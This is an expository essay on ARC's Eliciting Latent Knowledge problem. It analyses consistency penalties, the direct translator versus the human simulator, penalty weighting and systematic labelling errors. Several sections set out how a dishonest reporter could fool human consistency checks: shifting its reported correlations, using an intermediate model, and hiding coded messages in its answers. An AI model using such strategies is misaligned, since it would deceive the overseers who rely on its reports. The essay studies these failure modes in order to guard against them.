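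The idea has uses beyond this problem. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues trace several failures of current language models, including confident wrong answers, to the assumption that each output can be judged on its own.

### From many answers to one penalty

ARC's pseudocode for the penalty works as follows:

1. Choose a question with a fixed list of possible answers. It can cover several properties at once. Four yes-or-no properties, for example, have 16 possible combinations.
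2. Draw a situation and a sequence of actions from the dataset, run the predictor, and sample one outcome that it considers possible.
3. Ask the reporter which answer on the list best describes that outcome, and count the answer.
4. Repeat many times and divide each count by the total. The result is the joint distribution of the reporter's answers.
5. Have a human score how implausible it would be for a good predictor with a direct translator to produce this distribution.
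6. Multiply the score by the penalty weight and add it to the label loss.

The human never has to say what really happened in any of the sampled outcomes, so the sample can include cases that nobody could label.

Estimating the distribution could take a lot of computation. If an interesting kind of action occurs in one input in 1,000, the designer needs about a million runs of the predictor to see it 1,000 times. Christiano and colleagues suggest sampling the relevant cases more often and choosing checks adversarially, so that training concentrates on the checks the reporter is likely to fail.

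### The tampering calculation

In one example, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops the theft. Normally the vault has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors to hide the theft. The diamond looks safe in either case.

Now let X be an innocuous-looking property of some action sequences, such as accessing the same memory location over and over. Repeated access can corrupt nearby memory, which is a first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor accounts for this and gives tampering a 49% chance when X is present, with the chance of a successful defence still at 1%. The human can notice X but doesn't see why it matters, so leaves both chances at 1%.

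Suppose that both treat tampering and defence as independent. The chance that the diamond looks safe, given X, is then

predictor: r = 1 − 0.51 × 0.99 = 49.5%

human: q = 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

Christiano and colleagues round these to 50% and 2%. The direct translator reports the predictor's own probabilities, which are 49% for tampering, 1% for a safe diamond, and 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.49% for both together.

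The human simulator takes the video from the predictor, so it sees a safe-looking diamond 49.5% of the time. It then reasons as a person would. One of two unlikely things must have happened, and they were equally likely beforehand:

P(tampered | looks safe) = 0.01 / 0.0199 = 50.3%

P(both | looks safe) = 0.01 × 0.01 / 0.0199 = 0.50%

In the remaining cases the diamond is visibly gone, and the simulator reports neither tampering nor a safe diamond. Its overall rates are therefore 49.5% of its rates in the other cases, or 24.9% for tampering, 24.9% for a safe diamond and 0.25% for both.

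| Reporter | Tampered | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Human simulator | 24.9% | 24.9% | 0.25% | 6.2% |

In 1,000 samples with X, the simulator would report both events two or three times, compared with about 62 if the events were independent. It rarely reports both because a person who has one explanation for the safe-looking diamond no longer needs the other.

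Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% as the simulator's joint figure, but it should probably be 0.25%. They explain in a footnote that they got the simulator's 25% for tampering by multiplying the human's 50%, given a safe-looking diamond, by the predictor's 50% chance that the diamond looks safe. They seem to have skipped that multiplication for the joint figure. Their argument still holds, because both numbers are far below 6%.

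The direction of the correlation depends on who expects the diamond to look safe more often. Write a and b for the human's probabilities of tampering and defence given X. The simulator reports

P(tampered) = ra/q,  P(safe) = rb/q,  P(both) = rab/q

and therefore

P(both) / [P(tampered) × P(safe)] = q/r

This ratio is about 1/25 in the example. If the human instead expects the diamond to look safe more often than the predictor does, the ratio is above 1 and the correlation is positive. For example, if a and b are both 50%, q is 75%. If the predictor's r is 30%, the simulator reports 20% for each event and 10% for both, compared with 4% for both if the events were independent. The checker can estimate r by including "the diamond looks safe" among the properties in the question, and then penalise whichever correlation a human simulator would produce.

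All of this assumes that the simulator reports probabilities or picks one of the possible stories at random. If it always gave the most likely story, and people considered a successful defence slightly more likely than tampering, it would never report tampering. Its answer would then never change, so it couldn't correlate with anything. Since the pseudocode calls for the best description of each outcome, a working version would have to deal with this problem, perhaps by having the simulator report probabilities.

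### When the events really do exclude each other

Tampering and defence need not be independent. For example, the vault might have the resources for only one. Christiano and colleagues claim that the human simulator will still show the larger negative correlation whenever the predictor expects the diamond to look safe more often than the human does. This is too strong. The simulator's answers depend only on r and the human's prior beliefs, so they stay the same however tampering and defence are related in the predictor's model.

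Suppose that, given X, the predictor assigns tampering and defence a 25% chance each and no chance of occurring together. The direct translator's answers then have a correlation coefficient of −0.33, on a scale from 0 (no correlation) to −1 (the strongest possible negative correlation). The human simulator's coefficient is −0.32, so a penalty on negative correlation would be slightly larger for the direct translator, even though it answers truthfully.

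This should be uncommon, because the real events have to be more anticorrelated than people expect, by a wider margin than the simulator's error. Over many checks, such surprises ought to go in both directions and roughly cancel. They might not cancel if a single very large anticorrelation dominated the total, or if some agent in the environment was deliberately producing them.

### Conditional probabilities that a person trusts

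A simpler check compares the reporter's answers with conditional probabilities that people already know. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a person who believes that objects tend to stay where they are has a view about how likely a block is to be in a given place if it was there a moment earlier. One could estimate the same probability from the reporter's answers and penalise the squared difference. If the person's estimate is 0.99 but, according to the reporter's answers, the block stayed in place in only 9,000 of 10,000 samples, the penalty is (0.90 − 0.99)² = 0.0081.

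People rarely know such figures exactly, so the requirement can be looser. The designer might require only that A is more likely with B than without it, that a probability lies between 0.2 and 0.6, or that two events are close to independent once a third is known.

These checks would also fix a flaw in ARC's penalty on reporters that work with many predictors. The flaw is that the simplest alternative predictor predicts with certainty that nothing interesting ever happens. Its individual predictions look fine, but it gives almost every event far too low a probability, which a check on conditional probabilities would reveal.

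A human simulator should pass most of the checks, since it uses the human's own expectations to fill in whatever the camera can't see. It has trouble only when the video departs from those expectations, as it does with X. The designer also has to leave out of the checks any beliefs that might be mistaken. If the human puts the probability of tampering given X at 1%, a check on that belief would penalise the direct translator's 49% more than the simulator's 25%.

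Christiano and colleagues don't know how to set up such checks in general. The checks have to tolerate human error without becoming trivial, someone has to choose which inputs to average over, and probabilities may be the wrong thing to compare. The researchers see a bigger obstacle, though. They wouldn't know how to turn a check into a training method even if the honest reporter passed it perfectly on any set of inputs.

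### How a reporter can look consistent and still be wrong

In the tampering example, a reporter passes the independence check if its joint figure equals the product of the other two. It must also agree with the video, which shows a safe-looking diamond 49.5% of the time. Together these require

(1 − P(tampered)) × (1 − P(safe)) = 0.505

The direct translator reports the true rates, 49% for tampering and 1% for a safe diamond, and these satisfy the equation. The same rates swapped between the two events also satisfy it. A reporter can also stay close to the human's view, in which the two explanations are equally likely, by giving 28.9% for each and 8.4% for both. It then passes the check while reporting a safe diamond nearly 29 times as often as it should.

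Christiano and colleagues describe a general way for a bad reporter to find answers like these:

- It starts with the human simulator's probabilities.
- It looks for a property X of the current input and two events, Y and Z, that human simulation would make suspiciously correlated when X is present.
- It works out the direction of that correlation, which may require simulating many other inputs with X.
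- It shifts its answers about Y and Z in the opposite direction, while leaving its predictions about the video unchanged.
- It repeats this for enough combinations to bring the penalty down.

If the human penalises negative correlation, the reporter can even overcorrect by producing a positive one, which will make it seem more consistent than the direct translator. A better check would give the direct translator the lowest possible penalty, but that seems hard to do when the human's own model has systematic errors.

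### The intermediate-model reporter

Working out the direction of the correlation takes the most computation, because it depends on how the human's probabilities differ from the predictor's. The obvious method is to run the predictor on several inputs with X. In ARC's counterexamples, the predictor is so large that a reporter which runs it may lose its advantage over direct translation.

A method that takes less computation uses an intermediate model, slightly better than the human's and far smaller than the predictor. Where the intermediate model disagrees with the human, the human is probably wrong, so the reporter can use the disagreement to decide which way to shift its answers. If the human's Bayes net has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹²N, then running the intermediate model 1,000 times takes computation on the order of 2,000N. A direct translator that reads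 only 1% of the predictor handles 10¹⁰N, five million times as much.

One objection is that a model of size 2N will miss most of what a model of size 10¹²N captures. The smaller model might represent the fact that repeated memory access can corrupt a camera, but not some more unusual attack. On inputs with that attack, the reporter couldn't identify which correlation to hide and would fail the check, while the direct translator would pass.

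The reporter may not need to detect every disagreement between the human and the predictor. The largest disagreements produce the most suspicious correlations, and an intermediate model is likely to detect many of them. A rough estimate of each disagreement may also be enough. In the tampering example, the uncorrected simulator has a correlation coefficient of −0.32. If the intermediate model puts the chance of a safe-looking diamond at 40% instead of 49.5%, and the reporter corrects for that, the coefficient shrinks to −0.07. With an estimate of 30%, it shrinks only to −0.15. Rough estimates therefore help, but they have to be fairly close to remove most of the correlation.

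None of this shows that a model twice the human's size would notice most of the large disagreements. That depends on how predictive ability grows with size, and the counterexample assumes a convenient answer. The intermediate-model reporter will probably do a little worse than the direct translator on consistency but use much less computing time. A designer might or might not be able to choose penalty weights that reverse the result.

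The reporter could also use the intermediate model only when it is confident that the model understands everything relevant, and translate directly otherwise. It would then need a quick way to tell the cases apart. If it had one, giving the intermediate model's answer outright would take less time than adjusting a human's answer to look consistent, and a reporter that did so would be fairly honest.

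### How much of the argument ARC established

Christiano and colleagues call this argument very far from watertight. They suspect that some cheating strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. In practice, people seem to choose among consistent stories using other preferences, such as a preference for simple theories that have worked before. This is a reason to expect that cheating is possible, and the swapped probabilities above show that it is for one check, but it doesn't prove that a reporter could cheat on every collection of checks.

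The claim that cheating is fast is also heuristic. It assumes that the game depends mostly on the human's model and that a suitable intermediate model exists. Christiano and colleagues describe their cheating algorithm as a rough sketch. To reject the penalty properly, they would want to write out the checks and the algorithm in full and verify that it achieves a low loss.

Cheating could also be slow, because the reporter has to answer about each input without access to the other inputs the checker will compare with it, and there are exponentially many possible sets of these. Christiano and colleagues compare this with a result in complexity theory about a weak verifier who questions powerful provers. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply with a manageable amount of memory. Two provers who can't communicate have to give compatible answers without knowing what the other was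 asked, and in general they can't work out how to do this even in exponential time. The verifier can therefore check many more kinds of claim with two provers than with one. It is unknown whether human judgements of plausibility would put a reporter in a similar position.

In its contest announcement, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it suspected that a solution would need a loss term that depends on the model's internal structure, not just its behaviour. If a loss based only on behaviour did work, ARC thought it was most likely to be one that is computationally hard to game, perhaps because of consistency checks.

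Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that supports part of the pessimistic case. They model training with causal influence diagrams, graphs that show how facts about the world, an agent's decisions and its rewards affect one another. They assume that an evaluator rewards each answer according to its own best guess, which is always right on the training inputs but sometimes wrong elsewhere. If training selects only for optimal performance on the training inputs, it may produce an "evaluation simulator", a human simulator generalised to any kind of evaluator. In their example of an AI that judges code, the simulator gives wrong answers about bugs too subtle for the engineer who supplied the labels to notice.

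Friedl and colleagues' theorem is narrower than their summary of it, which covers every feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour and so would include ARC's penalty. The theorem applies to rewards that match the evaluator's best guess about each answer, and to training that favours neither the honest agent nor the simulator. If a correlation penalty gives the simulator a higher loss on the training inputs, training favours the honest agent. An intermediate-model reporter with an equally low loss would bring the ambiguity back, but the theorem doesn't show that one exists. The theorem also assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so it doesn't cover the mismatch that ARC's counterexamples depend on.

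### Answers that should change only a little

Sam Marks, one of the contest's winners, proposed checking whether small changes in the world produce small changes in the answers. In the Alignment Research Center's illustration, a robber steals the diamond behind a screen that shows a film of the untouched room. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, then half as long on each attempt as on the one before. By the tenth attempt it goes up in about two milliseconds, between two camera frames, so the video shows nothing unusual.

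A direct translator gives almost the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, whereas a human simulator reports that the diamond is missing in the first nine and safe in the tenth. The simulator infers the state of the world from the video, and this inference can change abruptly even when the video depends smoothly on the world.

The penalty needs a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious choice is the distance between the predictor's internal states. If z and z′ are two such states and f is the reporter's answer to a question, one could use

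R = average of [f(z) − f(z′)]² over pairs with ‖z − z′‖ below some limit

The questions should be ones whose answers people expect to change smoothly, such as where an object is or which way it faces.

In the counterexample, the predictor again stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" hardly changes the state but reverses what it represents, so the direct translator's answers have to change abruptly, and the human simulator may be the smoother of the two. The designer could have the predictor produce a smoother representation, but nobody knows whether one always exists. The world itself can also change abruptly, as when a slight difference in a ball's momentum decides which of two very different places it reaches a few seconds later. ARC found no definition of continuity that reliably favoured the direct translator.

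For a linear probe, this penalty is close to the L2 penalty on the weights that the probe probably already has. If two lists of d activations differ by a small step of length ε in a random direction, the average squared change in the probe's score is ε²‖w‖²/d, where w is the probe's weight vector. Penalising that change therefore penalises ‖w‖², which favours salient features in the same way. Carefully chosen pairs could do more, because they would penalise changes along particular directions.

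Other entrants wanted to reward reporters for changing their answers, since a human simulator can't distinguish between two worlds that produce identical videos. The reward could depend on how strongly the answers respond to the predictor's state. A bad reporter can earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to select one of the stories a human would consider possible. Its answers then vary between identical videos in a way that is unrelated to what happened.

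Abram Demski's proposal checks consistency by intervening on the predictor. The designer makes the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that changes the reporter's answer to one question, such as whether the diamond is safe. The predictor then recomputes everything that depends on the changed part, and a human judges whether the reporter's other answers fit. In ARC's counterexample, the reporter monitors one small part of the predictor's state and simulates a human while that part looks normal. When the part is altered, the reporter interprets the change as a coded description of a hypothetical situation and simulates a human thinking about that situation. Changing this part is then the smallest intervention, and the resulting answers seem plausible.

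### Looking for the reason behind the consistency

All these reporters succeed by adjusting their answers to the test. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest examining the reason the answers are consistent. A predictor that correctly predicts that dropped objects will fall must have some internal structure corresponding to that regularity, and a direct translator's answers are consistent because they expose that structure. A human simulator's answers are consistent largely because it searches for a story that a person would accept. In 2021, the researchers considered this probably their most exciting approach, although they had no good account of what a "reason" was or how to use one.

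The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* develops the idea into a procedure. The procedure starts with cases without tampering, in which the predicted video regularly shows the diamond still in the vault, and looks for the normal reason it does. For each new case, it tests whether the same reason explains why the diamond appears on camera. If it does, the center thinks one could plausibly define the robber's action as not stealing the diamond. The test depends on how the predictor arrives at the video, so a convincing answer from the reporter doesn't help a theft pass.

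## Choosing the weights when penalties pull in different directions

A penalty on inconsistency favours the direct translator over the intermediate-model reporter, and a penalty on computing time does the opposite, so the result of training depends on the penalties' relative weights. In 2022, people commenting on the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement argued about whether a designer could simply choose weights that make training produce the translator.

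### The case for tuning, and the reply

The intermediate-model reporter fails the checks on any attack too exotic for its model, while the translator passes. A commenter concluded from this that if these are the only competitors, some choice of weights should make the translator win.

A defender of ARC's counterexample replied that the intermediate-model reporter still scores best overall if it fails few enough checks, because it is faster and simpler.

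The commenter expected a model of size 2N, only twice the size of the human's model, to repair a small fraction of the discrepancies. But the defender expected it to repair most of the ones that matter, because the enormous predictor isn't that much better at prediction.

Neither side had evidence. Diminishing returns seem plausible for average prediction accuracy, but a predictor could be only slightly better on average and still be much better at foreseeing rare, sophisticated tampering. Sampling such cases more often would give them more influence on the penalty, but this is possible only if a person can recognise them.

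The commenter also doubted that a reporter could save much time by translating only when the intermediate model can't handle an input, because the reporter has to simulate many other inputs. If one in 100 of those contains an exotic attack and the reporter simulates 1,000, it has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of avoiding them all. It would almost always have to translate at least once, and would lose much of its speed advantage.

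### Three reporters and two weights

Suppose three reporters have the same label loss, and the designer adds a penalty that gives weight a to inconsistency and weight b to a combined measure of computing time and complexity.

| Reporter | Inconsistency | Cost | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 1 | 1 | a + b |
| Intermediate-model reporter | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1a + 2b |
| Direct translator | 0 | 10 | 10b |

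Which reporter has the lowest total penalty depends only on the ratio a/b. Below about 1.1, it is the simulator, because a + b is less than 0.1a + 2b. Above 80, it is the translator, because 10b is less than 0.1a + 2b. Between those ratios, it is the intermediate-model reporter.

Without the intermediate-model reporter, the translator would have needed a ratio of only 9. How much harder the intermediate model makes the designer's job depends on the fraction of the inconsistency it removes. If its reporter still costs 2, the results are:

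| Inconsistency removed | Intermediate-model reporter wins between | Translator wins above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | never | 9 |
| 20% | 5 and 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 and 16 | 16 |
| 90% | 1.1 and 80 | 80 |
| 99% | 1.01 and 800 | 800 |

If the commenter was right that a model of size 2N repairs only a small fraction of the discrepancies, that model hardly changes the ratio the translator needs, but if the defender was right, the ratio may have to be far higher. Either way, some ratio lets the translator win, because it has the lowest inconsistency of the three reporters and a large enough value of a will always outweigh the other penalties. The commenter's conclusion is therefore correct for these three.

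But there is no reason to expect only one intermediate model. Suppose a slightly larger one has inconsistency 0.01 and cost 4. It overtakes the smaller one at a ratio of about 22 and has the lowest total penalty until the ratio reaches 600. Each further model that removes most of the remaining inconsistency for a modest increase in cost raises the translator's threshold again.

### Why nobody can locate the threshold

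The ratio at which the translator overtakes a rival is

(translator's cost − rival's cost) / (rival's inconsistency − translator's inconsistency)

The designer would need to measure a direct translator to calculate the right weights, but anyone who had one and could recognise it would not need the penalties.

Designers usually choose a penalty weight by training with several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out labelled examples. They can't use this method to find which ratio is high enough here, because the three reporters differ only on questions that people can't answer and therefore can't label.

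The designer could raise the ratio gradually and watch for abrupt changes. In the three-reporter example, measured inconsistency drops from 1 to 0.1 when the ratio passes 1.1. A designer who stopped at 50 might well think the reporter was the translator, because it would have excellent labels and 90% less inconsistency. Going on to 100 would reveal a second drop, to zero, but the designer still couldn't rule out that a cheating reporter had found another way to pass the checks.

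Calibration questions might help if the designer knows the answers but the labellers don't, as Jayabahu knew the secret bit. But a ratio that works for those questions may be too low for others. If the penalty for translation is 10 on the calibration questions and 100 on questions about an exotic attack, the threshold rises from 80 to 980.

If the ratio is very large, the computation penalty hardly counts, and that penalty was meant to discourage elaborate cheating. A reporter that passes every check after a huge amount of reasoning would score almost as well as the translator. A high ratio also favours the wrong reporter if the human checks are themselves mistaken, as the commenter conceded. The commenter asked whether ARC would still have a counterexample if the translator always had the lowest expected inconsistency. The defender suspected so but wasn't sure, and said a check with that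 property would be exciting.

### Ranking the penalties

The defender suggested ranking the penalties in strict order instead of adding them. This is called lexicographic optimisation, after the way dictionaries sort words by their first letter, using the second only to break ties. Training would first find the reporters with the lowest label loss, then keep the most consistent of those, and use the simplicity penalty only to choose among the rest. In the example, training would select the translator because 0 is less than 0.1, however much larger its simplicity penalty is.

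The method is useful beyond this problem. Gong, Liu and Liu (2021), in *Automatic and Harmless Regularization with Constrained and Lexicographic Optimization*, note that adding two losses requires someone to tune the coefficient by hand, and that a weighted sum is theoretically unsuitable when the losses are non-convex. One reason is that some compromises between two losses don't minimise any weighted sum. For example, the reporter that removes only 10% of the inconsistency is more consistent than the simulator and has a smaller simplicity penalty than the translator, but no ratio of weights makes it the best choice. Gong and colleagues use constrained optimisation instead.

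A standard way to rank losses is to minimise them one at a time, in order of importance, while keeping the more important ones within a tolerance of their best values. In *Fixed-Order Lexicographic Optimization via the λ-ladder Exponential Loss*, Calanzone, Gazzé and Bacon replace these stages with a single loss whose solutions approach the ranked solutions as a sharpness setting increases.

To set the tolerance correctly, the designer has to know how small the intermediate-model reporter's inconsistency is, which is the same information needed to set the ratio. In the example, the translator wins if the tolerance allows 0.05 of extra inconsistency. If it allows 0.2, the intermediate-model reporter also qualifies, and it wins because its simplicity penalty is lower. A tolerance of zero isn't practical when the penalty is estimated from random samples. With 1,000 samples, an estimated rate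 of 25% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so even a perfectly consistent reporter will show some apparent inconsistency.

Strict ordering also makes any mistake in the top-ranked loss decisive. The defender objected that people are wrong about some correlations, so the intermediate-model reporter may look more consistent than the translator. Even a small advantage of this kind would decide the outcome under strict ordering, while the other terms in a weighted sum might outweigh it.

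### Training at many weights

A designer might avoid choosing a single ratio by training reporters at many ratios. In its 2021 report, ARC recommends something like this for anyone who had to deal with a powerful AI system at short notice. They would train a varied set of reporters with different combinations of penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter reports tampering. In the example, ratios of 1, 10 and 100 would produce one reporter of each kind. If a robber then stole the diamond undetectably, only the translator would report tampering, but one such report would be enough to treat the plan as dangerous.

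The argument relies on bad reporters erring as a human simulator does, by wrongly reporting that all is well. A lone warning therefore deserves attention. ARC notes that this no longer holds if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms, or simply for differing from the others. False alarms also increase as the set grows. If each of 50 reporters wrongly reports tampering in 1% of safe cases, independently of the others, the set rejects 39% of safe plans.

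Some contest entrants proposed the opposite, keeping the reporters that agree with most of the others. The Alignment Research Center objected that this can only help if the set already contains direct translators. If the penalties favour one kind of human simulator, most of the reporters will probably be of that kind, and selecting for agreement will favour them further.

At least one weight doesn't have to be guessed. ARC's penalty on reporters that fit many predictors measures how much a reporter helps to describe its predictor, and the complexity penalty measures the length of the reporter's own description. Both are description lengths, so ARC says they must count equally. Description length and computing time have no common unit, and ARC left the weight between them adjustable.

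### Using consistency to shorten the translator's description

These approaches all leave the translator's large penalty in place and try to outweigh it. Christiano had tried to reduce the penalty itself in a series of posts earlier in 2021. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* starts with a model that learns to do a task, such as making money, and also trains on questions that people can answer reliably, so it could learn to answer as either a translator or a simulator.

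To illustrate the proposed remedy, Christiano supposed that the predictor takes a trillion bits to describe, the direct translator another 10,000 and the human simulator only another 1,000. The simulator is short because a predictor this good already contains a model of people, so the simulator only has to find what that model would answer. An ordinary simplicity penalty then favours the simulator by 9,000 bits.

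The remedy uses agreement between the two reporters to compress the predictor. If a condition rules out all but 8 of 1,024 candidates, it takes 3 bits to pick one of the survivors instead of 10. Christiano's procedure therefore has two stages:

1. Specify both reporters and half of the predictor, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. Fill in the other half, on the condition that both reporters give the same answers to the training questions. Very few possible models of people use language correctly. If the fraction is 1 in 2^10,000, the condition saves 10,000 bits, and this stage takes N/2 − 10,000.

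The total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the human simulator alone. Consistency saves as many bits as the translator's description adds, so the translator has no advantage. Christiano hoped to give it one by adding questions on which a more careful labelling process corrects a simpler one.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Hubinger, 2021) describes several ways to defeat the proposal, which Hubinger worked on with Christiano. In the most general one, a bad model can use the same trick with a different condition. It could leave the whole predictor to the second stage and require only that the predictor's conclusions be logically consistent, which might save even more bits. The honest model can impose that condition too, but if the two conditions rule out some of the same candidates, their savings overlap.

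Suppose, with invented numbers, that logical consistency saves 50,000 bits and that these include 4,000 of the 10,000 bits saved by agreement. The bad model takes N + 1,000 − 50,000 = N − 49,000 bits. The honest model also saves the remaining 6,000 bits from agreement, so it takes N + 11,000 − 50,000 − 6,000 = N − 45,000 bits, which is 4,000 more than the bad model. The translator saves more bits than it adds only if the savings from agreement remain after accounting for every other condition that a bad model might use.

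One of Hubinger's repairs requires the two reporters to agree on all possible inputs, except those that the modelled people couldn't be expected to understand. The exception is needed because people give wrong answers about things they don't understand. But a predictor that models people as having "rocks for brains" satisfies the requirement automatically, since there is nothing those people could be expected to understand. Such a predictor wouldn't fit the training data, but it is so simple that the condition no longer rules out the simple candidates, and the saving in complexity that was supposed to offset the translator's complexity disappears. Hubinger considered this problem basically fatal to the repaired version.

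In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano (2021) found a further difficulty when the predictor and people describe the world in different terms. The translator then needs a map from the predictor's states to human ones, while the human simulator needs the human's model of the world. Requiring the two models to agree about what people observe can shorten either description. People may have arrived at their model by looking for simple ones that predict well, in which case it already adds very little to a simplicity penalty. There is no similar reason to expect the map to be short. Christiano wasn't confident in this argument and thought the map might still save as much description length as it adds.

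The same post considers a penalty on uncertainty. A human simulator spreads its probability over every state of the world that fits the video, so the translator, which is usually more definite, could score better. But training might produce a reporter that works out which probabilities will get the best expected score and reports those. No other reporter can score higher, and Christiano thought this one would be about as simple as the human simulator. The contest announcement recommends testing any proposed loss, including a combined one, in the same way, by supposing that the model chooses its output to minimise that loss.

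ARC's report later applied compression to the reporter itself. If the predictor reasons about quarks, an exact definition of a diamond might be very long. The designer could instead learn a short description of a family of possible definitions, and search the family for one that fits what people know about diamonds, for example that they are rare, hard and sparkly. Only the description of the family would count toward the reporter's length. A few facts may be enough to identify diamonds, and the designer can then use the rest to check whether the search found the right definition.

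The objection is that the family must exclude the human simulator, which also fits everything people believe about diamonds. Otherwise, the search may find the simulator first. ARC proposed learning the family instead of designing it by hand, but didn't know whether a suitable family exists.

### Letting a person play the penalised game

ARC also considered pairing the penalties with imitative generalisation. In this method, training searches for information that a person, usually with AI assistance, could use to do the task well, rather than for a network that answers questions directly. The person's judgement of which information is plausible helps guide the search.

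The pairing is meant for bad reporters that contain a direct translator, such as the one that translates until it detects that the competent robber has fooled everyone. If the designer knew the reporter's shortcuts, training could search for a translator that gets a low penalty when combined with them, and the designer could remove the shortcuts and keep the translator. But the shortcuts depend on the predictor, the data and the human's model, so nobody can list them beforehand.

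ARC proposes having an assisted person play the penalised question-answering game as well as possible. Training gives the person whatever information helps, which may include both the translator and the shortcuts. The designer then asks the same person to use that information to give the best answers instead of the ones with the lowest penalty. The penalties therefore only have to make a direct translator useful for winning, which is a much weaker requirement on the weights than making honesty the winning strategy. In the three-reporter example, a ratio below 80 would be enough if it favoured a reporter with a translator inside it.

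The method has to find shortcuts at least as well as ordinary training does, or a network with better shortcuts will outperform the person. ARC thought human judgement might give the person an advantage. But the information also has to be in a form that a person can use, and putting it in that form may take much more work than building it directly into a network. A network might be able to use a map from trillions of variables to the word "diamond" that no person could follow. The pairing also fails if the best strategy involves no translation, as with an intermediate-model reporter that doesn't need to use the predictor's concepts.

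### Rewarding answers that a second model can use

The largest group of prize-winning contest entries added a reward for useful answers. A second model uses the reporter's answers for some task, and the reporter gets a higher reward when the second model does well. Most entrants had the second model guess the predictor's activations. Others had it predict future observations, tamper with the sensors, or defend them.

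This reward improves on rewarding variety alone, because a reporter can vary its answers by using the predictor's state as a random seed. Those answers may contain information about the predictor, but that information could be very hard for a second model with limited computing power to recover. A direct translator's answers describe the predictor's state in a form that is easy to use.

A reporter can also make its answers useful by putting coded messages in them (steganography). If it can phrase each answer in four equivalent ways, the choice of phrasing carries 2 bits, and 1,000 answers carry 2,000 bits whatever the reporter says about the diamond. It can also encode messages in its answers to questions on which people are unsure. If the true answer to such a question is "yes" 90% of the time, an honest answer carries 0.47 bits on average, while an answer that follows a code can carry a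 full bit. The Alignment Research Center thought that such channels are almost always available, and gave only honourable mentions to entries that these channels defeated.

The better entries limited both channels by removing differences in wording or allowing only a few possible answers, and by adding consistency constraints so that the reporter couldn't make up each answer independently. Consistency is more useful here than it is alone because it only has to make encoding messages in the answers so difficult that honest answers become the easiest way to inform the second model. It doesn't have to identify the truth. The weights still matter, because a reporter will give some inconsistent answers if the reward for a coded message is large enough.

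In ARC's harder counterexample, the reporter encodes its message by choosing among complete, consistent stories. For instance, it could invent events on the far side of the moon, which hardly affect the answers to any other question. The designer can leave out obviously irrelevant questions, but wherever tampering is plausible, the observations also leave many relevant facts undetermined, including whether any tampering occurred. The reporter may therefore use its answer to that question as part of the code. ARC didn't know whether a reporter could always find such a code efficiently. It treated the claim that one could as an additional pessimistic assumption and awarded these entries prizes.

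Giving the answers to a person instead of a second model doesn't avoid the problem. The human simulator has access to the predicted video and describes a world in which a person would expect to see it. Its answers may help a person predict the video better than true answers would. If the diamond is gone and the camera is showing a recording, someone who believes the diamond is safe will correctly expect to see it in the next frame, but someone told only that it was stolen may not.

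In a related proposal, the predictor gives part of its work to another AI system that reasons with human concepts. A human simulator would save no computation here, because it can describe the result only after the predictor has finished. A direct translator could save some by describing the situation earlier and letting the other system work out what follows. But the reporter could also save computation by describing an imaginary room with a computer that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs, and whose output determines what happens next. The other system would then do that calculation, and its beliefs about the room would have almost nothing to do with the vault.

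## What systematic labelling errors do to a penalised reporter

Every comparison so far has assumed that the training labels are correct. In that case, the direct translator and the human simulator fit them equally well, and the penalty determines which one training selects. But real labels contain mistakes, and some of these make the human simulator fit the labels better than the translator does. The penalty must then outweigh that advantage to favour the translator.

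### Random and systematic errors

Suppose labellers sometimes press the wrong button by accident. If these slips are unrelated to the case being labelled, no reporter can predict them. The translator and the simulator give the same answer in these cases, so each wrong label increases their training losses by the same amount.

A systematic error is a labelling mistake that follows a pattern, so a learner can predict and copy it. For example, the labellers might always mistake a glass replica for the diamond when the vault is dark. They would then label the diamond as safe, which matches the simulator's answer and makes the translator's answer, that the diamond is gone, count as a mistake.

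Collecting more labels per case helps only with random errors. If five labellers each err independently in 10% of cases, their majority is wrong in about 0.9%. If all five mistake the replica for the diamond, the majority is wrong every time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute about debates between AI systems, argues that a procedure can reduce random error by sampling enough human answers, but can avoid a systematic error only by asking different questions. Checking whether labellers agree doesn't solve this either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions may bias many raters in the same direction, in which case their agreement is little evidence that their labels are correct.

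An error can be systematic without happening every time. Suppose one kind of tampering fools labellers in 30% of cases. A translator that gives yes-or-no answers still matches most of the labels. But probes usually train on the log loss on the labels, which rewards a reporter for predicting how often labellers will be fooled. A simulator that gives a 30% probability of "safe" has an average loss of 0.61 on these cases, while a translator that gives 1% has a loss of 1.39.

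### The margin a penalty has to provide

Suppose a share ρ of the labels is randomly wrong and a share ε is predictably wrong, and each mismatch between an answer and a label costs 1. With penalty R and penalty weight λ, the totals are

total loss of the translator = ρ + ε + λ × R(translator)

total loss of the simulator = ρ + λ × R(simulator)

The random errors cancel, and the translator has the lower total only if

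λ × [R(simulator) − R(translator)] > ε

If ε is 2% and λ is 0.1, training selects the translator only if the simulator's penalty is higher by more than 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. With R(simulator) = 0.8 and R(translator) = 0.5, the gap is 0.3. Leaving out ρ, the translator's total loss is then 0.07 and the simulator's is 0.08, so training selects the translator. With R(translator) = 0.65, the gap is only 0.15, and training selects the simulator even though the translator still has the lower penalty.

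The logarithmic loss can require a much larger gap. If the translator gives the wrong label a probability of 1% and the simulator gives it 99%, each wrong label adds about 4.6 more to the translator's loss than to the simulator's. The same 2% of labels then requires a gap of more than 0.92.

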